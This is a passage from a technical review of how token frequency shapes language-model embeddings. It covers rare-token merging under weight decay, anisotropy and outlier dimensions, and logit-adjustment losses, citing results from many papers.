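where n is the token's number of examples and n₀ is practically equal to the merging cutoff for a large vocabulary. Doubling λ_Z makes n₀ four times as large, with these effects:

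| Examples, as a multiple of the original n₀ | Loss | Loss after doubling λ_Z |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2.25 |

None of these tokens has merged, yet the rarest loses by far the most. (Pinto and colleagues give a different formula for the loss, a shared term minus M_k. It cannot be right in general, because it becomes negative for large margins, but their conclusion that rare tokens suffer more still holds.)

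Pinto and colleagues also argue that poor training cannot explain the effect, because the theory describes the best possible solution. Their runs were probably too short to reach it. The learning rate started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and fell along a cosine curve, so in the usual form of AdamW, a weight decay of 1.0 would by itself shrink a weight by only about 22% over the whole run. Two embeddings that started apart would keep most of their difference unless the gradients removed it. The experiment supports the claim that strong weight decay harms rare tokens, but not that it does so by merging their embeddings, because the paper does not report distances or angles between output embeddings.

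### The merging threshold for a vocabulary

The exact threshold of Hong and Ling invites a calculation for a large language model. Suppose it trains on N = 10¹² tokens, and a particular token occurs n = 1,000 times. The token should lose its distinctness when λ_Z exceeds

√n/N = √1,000/10¹² ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹

This is an illustration using a very rare token, not an estimate for any real model. In the earlier Zipf example with 50,000 tokens, even the rarest token would occur about 1.75 million times in a corpus of this size, and its threshold would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁹.

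Both numbers look so small that any realistic weight decay must exceed them, but this impression comes partly from the units. The loss is an average over 10¹² positions, whereas the penalty λ_H applies to the sum of the squared lengths of 10¹² features. Let μ = Nλ_H be the equivalent penalty on their average squared length. Since λ_Z² = λ_Wλ_H, the condition for merging becomes

n/N < λ_W μ

The left side is the token's share of the text, here one in a billion. If λ_W is 10⁻⁴, the token merges once μ exceeds 10⁻⁵. That penalty is weak but no longer extremely small, so the formula alone does not show that merging is inevitable.

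Language models also violate the assumptions behind it:

- The theorem needs a penalty on every feature. Many language models normalise the last hidden vector, so its length depends mostly on one learned set of gains shared by all contexts, and nothing penalises the individual features.
- It needs at least as many feature dimensions as classes, which language models usually lack. Their output embeddings can still all be different, but they cannot produce an arbitrary table of logits, which the proof requires.
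- It gives each context one correct label, whereas real contexts often allow several continuations.
- It has two class sizes, whereas token frequencies vary continuously. Dang and colleagues remove this restriction, but they still need the other three assumptions, and non-negative features as well.

Ambiguous contexts should make merging easier. Suppose two equally rare tokens compete and the context favours the right one with probability (1 + r)/2, so that r = 1 means certainty and r = 0 means no information. Separating their logits by a small amount lowers the loss by r times as much as when r = 1, while the penalty stays the same, so the threshold falls to r√n/N. With r = 0.1, a token needs a hundred times as many examples to remain distinct.

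AdamW has the opposite effect, because it divides the gradient by √v but not the decay term. The two terms balance when the average gradient equals −λ√v · w, so the decay acts like an ordinary penalty of strength λ√v. In the Coupled Adam experiments, v was roughly proportional to token frequency. The penalty on a token 10,000 times rarer than another would then be about 100 times weaker, which protects the embeddings that the theorem predicts will merge first.

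## How much of anisotropy comes from token frequency

The push on rare tokens can explain why a language model's output embeddings crowd together. But its hidden states, the vectors each layer computes for each position in a text, are often anisotropic too. Researchers disagree about whether token frequency causes both.

### Embedding tables and hidden states

The experiments with frozen rare tokens, gradient gating and Coupled Adam all measured embedding matrices, where an average cosine counts each vocabulary entry once. Studies of hidden states usually sample positions in a text, so a token counts as often as it occurs. In the Zipf example with 50,000 tokens, 25% of pairs drawn from the matrix consist of two tokens from the rarer half of the vocabulary, compared with only 0.4% of pairs drawn from text. Crowding among rare tokens therefore can't directly produce a high average cosine among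 hidden states.

Unequal token frequencies could contribute to anisotropy indirectly, because drifting rare-token embeddings affect the context features. But the embeddings drift only if the mean feature is nonzero, so the last hidden layer must already be somewhat anisotropic. The drift can then reinforce that anisotropy.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine between hidden states in each layer of GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that fills in masked words) and ELMo (an older model built from recurrent networks). He sampled 1,000 random word occurrences per layer, excluding words with fewer than five different contexts. In GPT-2, the average cosine was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in layer 12. Upper layers were generally more anisotropic in all three models. The only isotropic layer was ELMo's input layer,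 which builds word vectors from characters without using context. Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it.

A single coordinate can bring the average cosine between embeddings close to 1 without reducing the variation in the others, which can still carry information. Suppose 767 of 768 coordinates vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the last one always equals a. The average cosine is then about a²/(a² + 767), which is 0.6 for a = 34 and 0.99 for a = 276.

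### Outlier dimensions and frequent tokens

Trained transformers have a few such coordinates. *BERT Busters* (2021) found them in six models of the BERT family and four other transformers, and called them outlier dimensions. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment of disabling them, this time on the two in BERT-base, by setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random dimensions had no effect.

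They then compared the size of each hidden-state coordinate with the training frequency of the token at that position. The correlation was much higher for the two outlier dimensions than for random ones. For one, it peaked in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the dimension also did the most damage. For the other, it was strongest in the early layers, although disabling that dimension hurt word prediction most in the late layers.

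Token frequency matters in the last layer of a next-token model because a vector c shared by all context features adds w_v · c to the logit of token v in every context, exactly as an output bias would. In a model without biases, if the mean feature were zero, every token would have an average logit of zero, however common it was. For c alone to reproduce the frequencies in the Zipf example, it would have to raise the most common token's logit above the rarest token's by log 50,000, or 10.8. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) supports this account by tracing last-layer outlier dimensions in many recent models to a heuristic of always predicting frequent words. In these models, the other dimensions can together override the heuristic when a different word fits the context.

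When Puccetti and colleagues disabled BERT's outlier dimensions, the model did the opposite, predicting frequent tokens more often and rare ones less often. But they disabled the same dimensions in every layer, which damages the whole computation. In Pythia-12B, most of the last layer's outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so the two studies probably describe different mechanisms.

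To test for causation, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights and changed how often certain tokens occurred. One change made the separator token, which marks the end of a sentence, about ten times rarer. Another replaced many occurrences of frequent tokens with random rare ones.

| Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier | Difference |
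|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.7 |
| Separator only every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | 31.8 |
| Separator after every sentence, many frequent tokens replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% | 2.4 |

The last row fits the frequency hypothesis, since the model trained on flatter frequencies had no very damaging outlier. However, random replacements also corrupt the text, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker effect could partly reflect a worse model. The middle row is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis, because making a very common token rarer made the outlier more important. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more heavily on its one outlier. The table shows only how much disabling the outliers damages each model, so it does not establish how token frequency changes the average cosine.

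### Models without a long tail of tokens

If rare tokens were the only cause of anisotropy, transformers without rare tokens should not show it. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* by measuring the average cosine between random hidden states in three groups of models.

The first group consisted of language models that read characters or bytes. On text from WikiText-103, all of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to be more so. This is weaker evidence than it looks for causes other than token frequency. These models avoid the long tail of tens of thousands of rare tokens, but characters and bytes also have very unequal frequencies, and 13 of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text.

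The second group was the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. The average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer of all three. Whisper outputs subword tokens, so it is a poor test of whether anisotropy arises without token frequency effects, but wav2vec 2.0 learns from audio alone. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) also found strong anisotropy in a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model, especially in its last layers, with almost no negative cosines.

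The image models gave mixed results. The transformers BEiT and DeiT were anisotropic in some layers. DeiT is the clearest counterexample to the frequency account, because it learns to classify ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes of nearly equal size. But the transformer MiT was isotropic, and ViT had low average cosines throughout. Most of the convolutional networks, which don't use self-attention, were also isotropic.

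Comparing these results with those of Puccetti and colleagues shows that anisotropy and outlier dimensions can each occur without the other. They found damaging outliers in ViT, where disabling two dimensions lowered accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%, but none in wav2vec. Yet average cosines are low in ViT and high in wav2vec. Outlier dimensions can produce anisotropy, as the 768-coordinate example shows, but so can other things.

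Godey and colleagues also asked whether a common shift accounts for the high cosines, by testing whether each model's layers with a longer mean vector also had a higher average cosine. The two were correlated in most language models but not in HuBERT, one version of Whisper or GPT-2. In an earlier version of the work, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), they had interpreted the results for image models in the opposite way. The test is weak evidence in any case, because a high average cosine always means that the directions share a component. The length of the raw mean may not rise with the average cosine, because hidden states have different lengths in different layers.

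### How self-attention could create a shared component

Self-attention lets each position in a transformer take in information from other positions. Position i has a query q_i and every position j has a key k_j. The score for a pair is q_i · k_j, apart from a scaling factor, and a softmax over j turns the scores into weights. Position i then receives the weighted average of value vectors computed from the other positions.

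Averaging can make vectors more alike even without training or rare tokens. Godey and colleagues fed sequences of 512 random embeddings, all shifted by the same vector, through one untrained transformer block. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, regardless of the shift's length. This is likely because an untrained block spreads its attention widely. Averaging 512 independent vectors keeps what they share but shrinks their individual parts by a factor of about √512, or 23, so the block adds nearly the same vector to every position.

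The same test showed that larger shifts made attention sharper, meaning more concentrated on a few positions. Splitting each query and key into its mean and a remainder explains why:

q_i · k_j = q̄ · k̄ + q′_i · k̄ + q̄ · k′_j + q′_i · k′_j

The first two terms are the same for every j, so the softmax cancels them. The third term favours the same positions j by the same amount for every query. When the hidden states share a large component, q̄ is usually long and this term dominates, so all positions attend to the same few tokens. Puccetti and colleagues observed this pattern in BERT, where most positions attend to separators and punctuation. The pattern disappeared when they disabled the outlier dimensions.

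Godey and colleagues propose that training favours sharp attention and thereby causes the shift. In saved checkpoints of a BERT model, they found that the mean query and mean key of most attention heads gradually aligned, in the same or opposite directions, while attention sharpened. The equation weakens this evidence, because alignment between q̄ and k̄ affects only q̄ · k̄, the term that cancels. q̄ affects attention only through its relation to the differences between keys. The model was also trained on ordinary subwords, so the experiment doesn't exclude an effect of frequency. Godey and colleagues call their evidence correlational and don't claim to have proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

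Models without self-attention, such as ELMo and Mamba-130M, can also be highly anisotropic. Mamba-130M processes text by continually updating an internal state. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between these states, though they are not directly comparable to a transformer's hidden states.

Some transformers have little anisotropy. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024), a reply to the claim in the title of Godey and colleagues' paper, found that the large Pythia models have nearly isotropic embedding spaces. These models use self-attention and learn from ordinary text with a subword vocabulary, so neither self-attention nor unequal frequencies make strong anisotropy inevitable. Among six recent language models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most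 anisotropic model. Every language model trains on text with a long tail of rare tokens, so a difference that large must have other causes, such as the optimiser or the architecture.

The freezing experiment and Coupled Adam are good evidence that rare tokens cause much of the anisotropy in embedding matrices. Frequency plausibly contributes to the anisotropy of hidden states in the last layer of language models, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate its share.

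### Rare tokens keep moving

An embedding's position late in training also depends on its token's frequency. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed token embeddings through saved checkpoints, excluding the initial phase of training. They averaged each token's embedding over the checkpoints and measured how far the individual versions lay from that average. Frequent tokens stayed closer to their averages than rare ones did. In four Pythia and two SmolLM2 models, the correlation between this distance and log frequency was about −0.5, so frequency accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in distance.

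This is compatible with the finding that rare tokens crowd together, because Bernas and colleagues measured how far a token moves from its own average position, while crowding concerns how close tokens are to one another. If a hundred rare embeddings all move a long way by the same vector between two checkpoints, the distances among them do not change. Bernas and colleagues interpret the movement as random variation around a settled position, but their measure would not distinguish that from steady drift. An embedding that drifts steadily over a length L would also be away from its own average position, by L/4 on average. Comparing the directions in which different rare tokens move would distinguish the two.

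In the Pythia models, Adam's large steps when a rare token appears, and weight decay in between, are more likely causes than the push. The study describes its vectors as input embeddings, which the push doesn't act on because Pythia keeps its input and output matrices separate. Length may also contribute, since the study cites earlier work showing that rare tokens have longer embeddings. They would therefore show larger distances even if all tokens moved by the same fraction of their length.

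In two EuroBERT models, the correlation was much weaker, at about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that EuroBERT's developers balanced the amount of text from different languages. But EuroBERT also learns by predicting masked tokens, with half of all tokens masked, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of frequency.

Their theory connects this concentration to anisotropy. A curved surface is nearly flat close to any point. If vectors stay within a small distance t of a centre, they deviate from the flat approximation by an amount proportional to t². Weight gradients in the curved directions are then smaller than those in the flat directions by a factor of about t, so training mainly strengthens the few flat directions.

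To test this, they estimated the flat directions in ten models from the main directions of variation in early hidden states. Early in training, gradients were often at least ten times stronger along these directions than along an equal number of others. Much of that difference would be expected whatever the token frequencies, because the gradient on a weight matrix is a sum of products with the centred hidden states and so tends to be strongest where those states vary most. The test therefore supports the claim that gradients concentrate in a few directions more strongly than the claim that frequent tokens cause this.

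### Whether anisotropy does harm

Anisotropy makes cosines harder to interpret. Suppose all vectors have the same length and share a component that gives them an average cosine of 0.99. Two vectors whose individual parts are identical then have a cosine of 1, and two whose individual parts are opposite have a cosine of 0.98. At an average of 0.9999, the range shrinks to 0.0002. Subtracting the mean removes the shared component and restores the range, which is why it helps in tasks that compare vectors directly. Ethayarajh cites improvements from doing this with older, context-independent word vectors.

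A language model doesn't use cosines to predict the next token, so distorted cosines don't necessarily make its predictions worse. Yu and colleagues doubled the isotropy of their model's embeddings without changing its overall perplexity.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) suggests that anisotropy can distort a measurement without harming the model. It applies several measures of how far languages share internal representations to 21 models. One measure treats each language's tokens as a cloud of points and counts how often a token fits another language's cloud better than its own. All the models with high scores were so anisotropic at the measured layer that the method kept only two principal components, even in models with 5,120 dimensions. Two components may be too few to distinguish the languages, in which case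 the clouds overlap and the score is high whether or not the languages share representations. Yet the two model families that transferred skills best between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic, with average cosines of 0.99.

Results on other tasks are mixed. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that many studies found more isotropic text embeddings to be better for judging sentence similarity and retrieving documents, but that Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found no consistent benefit for clustering texts. It concludes that the best degree of isotropy depends on the task, and suggests that recent embedding models adjust their isotropy to suit the task.

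Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) controlled isotropy during training. According to Bernas and colleagues' summary, keeping or increasing anisotropy improved performance on later tasks in many settings. This is better evidence of how isotropy affects performance than a comparison of finished models, which differ in many other ways. For example, *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026), which investigated why multilingual models are worse than monolingual ones at distinguishing word senses, found that their isotropy was slightly lower, by 0.02 on its scale. But multilingual models also divide their capacity among languages, which could be what lowers their isotropy.

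Puccetti and colleagues note that outlier dimensions complicate quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. If one coordinate is hundreds of times larger than the rest, a single scale that covers them all leaves too few distinct values for the small ones, so quantisation methods have to treat the outliers separately.

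## Logit adjustment and other changes to the loss

Both the merging and the drift of rare classes come from minimising cross-entropy on classes of unequal frequency, so an obvious remedy is to change the loss. Researchers in image classification have tried many such changes. The best known is logit adjustment, which adds a multiple of the log class frequency to each logit during training or subtracts it afterwards. It works well on images when every class matters equally, but a language model's probabilities must match how often tokens occur.

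### An error that counts every class equally

If 99% of images belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class is wrong only 1% of the time. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, therefore aim at the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of the K classes:

(1/K) Σ_y P(prediction is wrong | class is y)

Predicting class y for an input x adds P(x | y)/K to the balanced accuracy, so the best prediction is the class under which x is most likely. By Bayes' rule, P(x | y) = P(y | x)P(x)/π_y, where π_y is the frequency of class y. P(x) is the same for every class, so the best prediction has the highest P(y | x)/π_y. If softmax turns the logits f_y into P(y | x), that is the class with the highest

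f_y − log π_y

Post-hoc logit adjustment trains a model as usual and then predicts the class with the highest f_y − τ log π_y. Because the logarithm is negative, subtracting it raises every logit, with the largest increases for the rarest classes. A τ of 1 is right if the model's probabilities are accurate, but networks are often badly calibrated, so tuning τ can help.

The other form puts the adjustment inside the training loss:

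−log [exp(f_y + τ log π_y) / Σ_c exp(f_c + τ log π_c)]

The model then predicts with f alone. Training fits the sum g_y = f_y + τ log π_y to the data, so g_y acts as an ordinary logit, and f_y is again g_y − τ log π_y. Predicting with f therefore leaves out the advantage that the added term gives frequent classes. With τ = 1, an example from a class 100 times rarer than its competitor needs an extra lead of log 100, or about 4.6, in f to reach the same loss.

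The two forms give the same predictions in convex problems, but a deep network may reach a different minimum with each. Using both at once would correct twice and favour classes with a high P(y | x)/π_y². *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports an example of correcting twice on a version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. Training with logit adjustment gave an accuracy of 47.2% overall and 26.1% on rare classes. Adding class-balanced resampling raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4%, but lowered it from 62.4% to 48.7% on frequent classes and to 45.0% overall.

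Menon and colleagues compared both forms with earlier methods on four image datasets. The table gives the balanced test error, and the results from their own experiments are averages over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 38.7% |
| Weight normalisation, best strength | 21.5% | 58.8% | 49.4% | 34.1% |
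| Post-hoc adjustment, τ = 1 | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
| Post-hoc adjustment, best τ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Adjusted loss, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 33.6% |

(The first three are long-tailed versions of the datasets. iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, is unbalanced to begin with.)

Logit adjustment always beats ordinary training, but its lead over weight normalisation is often small. Weight normalisation divides each class's weight vector by a power of its length, assuming that more frequent classes have longer vectors. Menon and colleagues found that this holds under gradient descent with momentum. Under Adam, more frequent classes had shorter vectors or length was unrelated to frequency, and normalising did not help. Most language models are trained with Adam, so weight normalisation is a poor candidate for them. Logit adjustment uses class frequencies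 directly instead of these lengths.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the derivation of logit adjustment also assumes that P(x | y) is the same in training and test data. A handful of examples is a poor sample of a rare class, so the model may learn an inaccurate representation of the class, and adding an offset to the class's logit cannot correct it.

The model's effective class frequencies may also differ from those in the data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore divides by the model's average predicted probability for each class instead of π_y. This raised accuracy on ImageNet and iNaturalist by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in models that other methods had already corrected for imbalance.

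### Why an additive adjustment fades

Logit adjustment adds a constant to each logit. Another family of losses multiplies the logits by a factor δ_y that depends on the class. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, show that the two behave very differently when a model can fit its training data perfectly. Their main theorem covers a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a score f. The loss on an example, with a weight ω_y, an offset ι_y and a factor δ_y, is

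ω_y log(1 + exp(ι_y − δ_y · y f))

Without weight decay, f keeps growing once the classifier gets every example right. The offset stays the same size, so its effect shrinks: an offset of 4.6 matters a lot when scores are around 5 but is negligible when they are around 500. Kini and colleagues prove that in the limit neither the offsets nor the weights affect the direction of the classifier. The factors still do, because they multiply f and their effect grows with it. Each class's final margin is inversely proportional to its factor, so the rare class needs the smaller factor to get the larger margin.

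Early in training, the smaller factor has the opposite effect. When all scores are zero, the gradient from each example is proportional to δ_y, so the rare class gets less weight than it would under ordinary cross-entropy. An additive offset can compensate for this, so Kini and colleagues combine the factor and the offset in their vector-scaling loss. The next table shows accuracy on balanced test sets at an imbalance ratio of 100, with class sizes that either decline gradually or take only two values.

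| Loss | CIFAR-10, gradual | CIFAR-10, two sizes | CIFAR-100, gradual | CIFAR-100, two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 39.5% |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 72.6% | 67.3% | 40.5% | 40.1% |
| Additive | 80.8% | 78.2% | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Multiplicative | 79.6% | 73.3% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Both | 80.8% | 79.1% | 43.5% | 46.5% |

The additive loss did better than the multiplicative one in every column, even though the theorem implies that its effect should disappear. This is probably because training stopped too early for the limit to apply. In a separate run, a multiplicative loss had reached only about 93% training accuracy after 200 passes. Combining the two losses could hardly do worse than either alone, because Kini and colleagues tuned the settings on the test images.

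Language models are even further from that limit, because the best logit difference between two correct continuations of a context is finite, and an additive offset would shift it permanently. The main theoretical objection to additive adjustment therefore mostly does not apply to language models.

### Restoring the symmetric geometry

Behnia, Kini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data*, extended the analysis to features that the model learns along with its classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five frequent classes and five rare ones, where each frequent class had 10 times as many examples as each rare one. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the squared length of a frequent classifier was about 2.8 times that of a rare one. (The text gives 2.8 as the ratio of the lengths themselves, but their formula gives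 2.7 for the squares.) Neither additive adjustment nor weighting the loss changed this ratio much. Multiplicative factors could change it over a wide range, including to 1.

Two versions of the multiplicative loss differ in where the factor goes. In the limit of very small weight decay, they lead to the margin problem behind the SELI geometry, with one of these conditions for each example of class y and each other class c:

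- Label-dependent temperature (LDT): δ_y(w_y − w_c) · h ≥ 1
- Class-dependent temperature (CDT): (δ_y w_y − δ_c w_c) · h ≥ 1

LDT is easy to solve by substitution. Let h′ = δ_y h. The condition becomes the ordinary one, (w_y − w_c) · h′ ≥ 1, but the penalty on the feature becomes ‖h′‖²/δ_y². A class with n_y examples therefore counts as if it had n_y/δ_y² of them. If Δ is the factor for frequent classes divided by the factor for rare ones, the classifiers follow the SELI geometry with an effective imbalance ratio of

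R/Δ²

With Δ = √R, the effective ratio is 1 and the classifiers form a simplex frame at any imbalance. In the three-class example with R = 100, setting Δ = 10 brings the cosine between the two rare classifiers from 0.46 back to −0.5. If Δ grows faster than √R, the problem reverses and the frequent classifiers become parallel as R goes to infinity.

CDT never restores the full symmetry, but it is more forgiving. If Δ = R^γ, the rare classifiers avoid becoming parallel for any γ of at least 1/6, and the frequent ones stay apart too. For ten classes, half of them rare, and R = 100, the formulas give these cosines between rare classifiers:

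| Loss | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.34 |
| LDT, Δ = 10 | −0.11 |
| CDT, Δ = 10 | −0.25 |

Networks trained at a ratio of 10 followed the predicted trends, but they converged more slowly when the factors were far from equal. Some CDT runs failed to fit all their training examples.

A symmetric geometry does not always give the best accuracy. Behnia and colleagues simulated test features that scatter around their class means, more widely for rare classes. The Δ with the lowest balanced error depended on how much wider the scatter was for rare classes.

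These results also concern only very small weight decay. For stronger weight decay, we can use the earlier calculation of the merging threshold. Additive adjustment leaves the threshold at √n_B/N, because two equally rare classes get the same offset. If they have merged, their probabilities are still equal, and separating them lowers the loss by as much as before. A multiplicative factor δ_B changes the threshold to δ_B√n_B/N. Kini and colleagues give the largest class a factor of 1 and rare classes smaller factors, which lowers the threshold and makes merging easier. Weighting the loss on each rare example by a factor a raises the threshold to a√n_B/N. So multiplicative losses can keep rare classifiers from becoming nearly parallel, but at ordinary weight decay, weighting the loss is more effective at preventing them from merging.

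### Fixing the classifiers in advance

If the simplex frame is the ideal arrangement, a network might not need to learn it. In *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) fix the classifiers to a random simplex frame before training and train only the rest of the network.

They prove that in the layer-peeled model with W fixed, every feature lines up with the classifier of its class, whatever the class sizes. The loss on an example then depends only on that example's own feature, so the problem splits into N separate ones. Class sizes determine how many copies of each problem there are, but not the solution. By symmetry, the best feature of limited length for class k points along w_k.

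In a real network, all examples share the weights of the earlier layers, so frequent classes can still dominate what those layers learn. Yang and colleagues do report significant improvements on several unbalanced datasets. They also replace cross-entropy with a squared loss that only pulls each feature towards the classifier for its class, because the fixed classifiers are already as far apart as possible.

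The method doesn't transfer directly to a vocabulary, which is too large for an exact simplex frame. A frame also places every pair of classes at the same angle, but trained output embeddings put words with similar uses close together. A model with fixed, nearly perpendicular output embeddings would lose that similarity at the output, and also at the input if the weights were tied. In the closest language experiment, Yu and colleagues froze the rare embeddings of a translation model and BLEU improved, so at least for rare tokens the loss of learned similarity did not outweigh the benefit.

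### Choosing well and predicting truthfully

An image classifier has to choose one label, and its designer may decide that every label matters equally, but a language model has to give each token its actual probability in the context. Cross-entropy trains it to do this, and sampling from the model produces natural text only if the probabilities are about right.

Suppose a common token makes up 0.1 of all text and has a probability of 0.6 in some context. A rare token makes up 0.0001 of the text and has a probability of 0.05 there. Dividing by the base rates gives

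0.6/0.1 = 6 and 0.05/0.0001 = 500

so logit adjustment chooses the rare token. It would already do so at τ = 0.36. The context has raised the rare token's probability 500-fold, which makes it the more distinctive choice, but it is the right continuation only 5% of the time, compared with 60% for the common one. The adjusted probabilities are worse still. Considering just these two tokens, the true odds are 12 to 1 in favour of the common one, and the adjusted odds are 83 to 1 against it. The expected loss rises from 0.27 to 4.1 nats.

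This would count as progress under the balanced error, which gives an obscure fragment the same weight as "the". In the Zipf example with 50,000 tokens, the rarer half of the vocabulary would carry half of the weight in the balanced error but make up only 6% of the text.

Weighting the loss distorts the probabilities in the same way. If each occurrence of token v counts a_v times, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is proportional to a_v P(v | context). With a_v = 1/π_v, this is the target of logit adjustment. *Token-level Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used milder weights, somewhat larger for rarer target tokens, and reported better translations, especially of sentences with many rare tokens. Some distortion is acceptable in translation because people judge the output text, not the probabilities.

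In principle, dividing each predicted probability by a_v and rescaling the results to sum to 1 recovers the true distribution. A language model could therefore be trained with extra weight on rare tokens, which would help it keep them apart under weight decay, and still predict tokens at the right rates. Likewise, a model trained with the adjusted loss gives ordinary probabilities if the offset stays in place during prediction.

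No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply logit adjustment to the whole vocabulary of a language model during pretraining. The results above all come from image datasets with at most several thousand classes.

### Starting the output bias at the log frequency

Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2023), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, use the same offset without changing the target. They initialize each token's output bias to the log of the token's frequency. In translation experiments, their models learned faster and performed better in the end.

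At the first training step, this model has the same loss as one trained with logit adjustment at τ = 1, since both add log π_v to the logits. Logit adjustment removes this offset at prediction time, which favours rare tokens. Meister and colleagues instead keep it as a part of the model that training can change, so the loss is still lowest at the true probabilities.

The better initialization also removes much of the early push on rare tokens. In the Zipf example, it lowers the initial loss from 10.8 to 7.6 nats and makes the total coefficients of push and pull equal at the start, when they would otherwise differ by a factor of eleven for the rarest token. The average initial gradient on the embedding of token v is then π_v(h̄ − h̄_v), where h̄ is the mean context feature and h̄_v is its mean over the contexts that v follows. The component shared by the two means cancels, so rare embeddings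 are pushed much less in a common direction.

This doesn't guarantee the right probabilities later, since Kar's simulated tokens also started at the correct frequencies and RMSProp still pushed many of their probabilities too low. The formula from *Prior2Posterior* suggests a correction that nobody appears to have tested on language models. It would multiply each probability by the token's true frequency, divide by the model's average prediction for that token, and rescale the results. This would raise the probabilities of exactly those tokens that the model underestimates on average.

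Models that start without this help learn frequencies anyway. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that biases in the last stage of BERT and GPT-2 play a large part in matching predictions to word frequency. GPT-2 has no output bias, but the fixed vector that its final layer normalisation adds to every context feature has the same effect. Weakening these biases favours rarer words, much like post-hoc logit adjustment with a prior that the model has learned. In one setting, this made generated text more diverse without lowering its quality. This result comes closest to a successful use of logit adjustment in a language model, although the change was made during generation rather than training.

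### Whether rare tokens deserve more weight

Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, give a reason not to correct the imbalance. They enlarged the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens with the same data and compute. Common words were already single tokens at the smallest size, so enlarging the vocabulary mainly made token frequencies more unequal. The overall loss fell, almost entirely because the models predicted the 2,500 most frequent words better, while the loss on rare words rose. Those frequent words make up about three quarters of the tokens in standard benchmarks, so the gain carried over to them.

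The result shows that a model can improve on the usual measures while getting worse at rare words. These measures follow the same skewed distribution as the training text, so they barely reflect such a decline. Chung and Kim changed the vocabulary rather than the loss, so their result does not show that giving rare words more weight in the loss would be harmful.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) measured that more directly, using pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, that cover 67 kinds of contrast. Each contrast has 1,000 pairs with common nouns, verbs and adjectives, 1,000 with rare ones and 1,000 with very rare ones, which occur about once in 6 to 60 million words of text. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

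All seven base models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families, gave much lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words. But average accuracy fell only from 77.5% with common words to 76.0% with very rare ones, and no model lost more than 2.6 percentage points. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

The average change is small, but the changes differ greatly between contrasts. The next table gives them in percentage points, from common to very rare words, averaged over six of the models. The models either score the sentences by probability or answer whether each one is grammatically acceptable.

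| Contrast | Accuracy with common words, by probability | Change | Accuracy with common words, by answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which verbs can be passive | 79.9% | −14.1 | 91.4% | −15.1 |
| Which noun a reflexive refers to | 65.3% | −9.9 | 90.5% | −17.9 |
| Which verbs can drop their object | 66.6% | −1.6 | 87.0% | −14.4 |
| Gender of reflexives | 97.4% | −7.5 | 97.9% | −8.5 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 65.5% | +9.1 | 82.3% | +5.0 |

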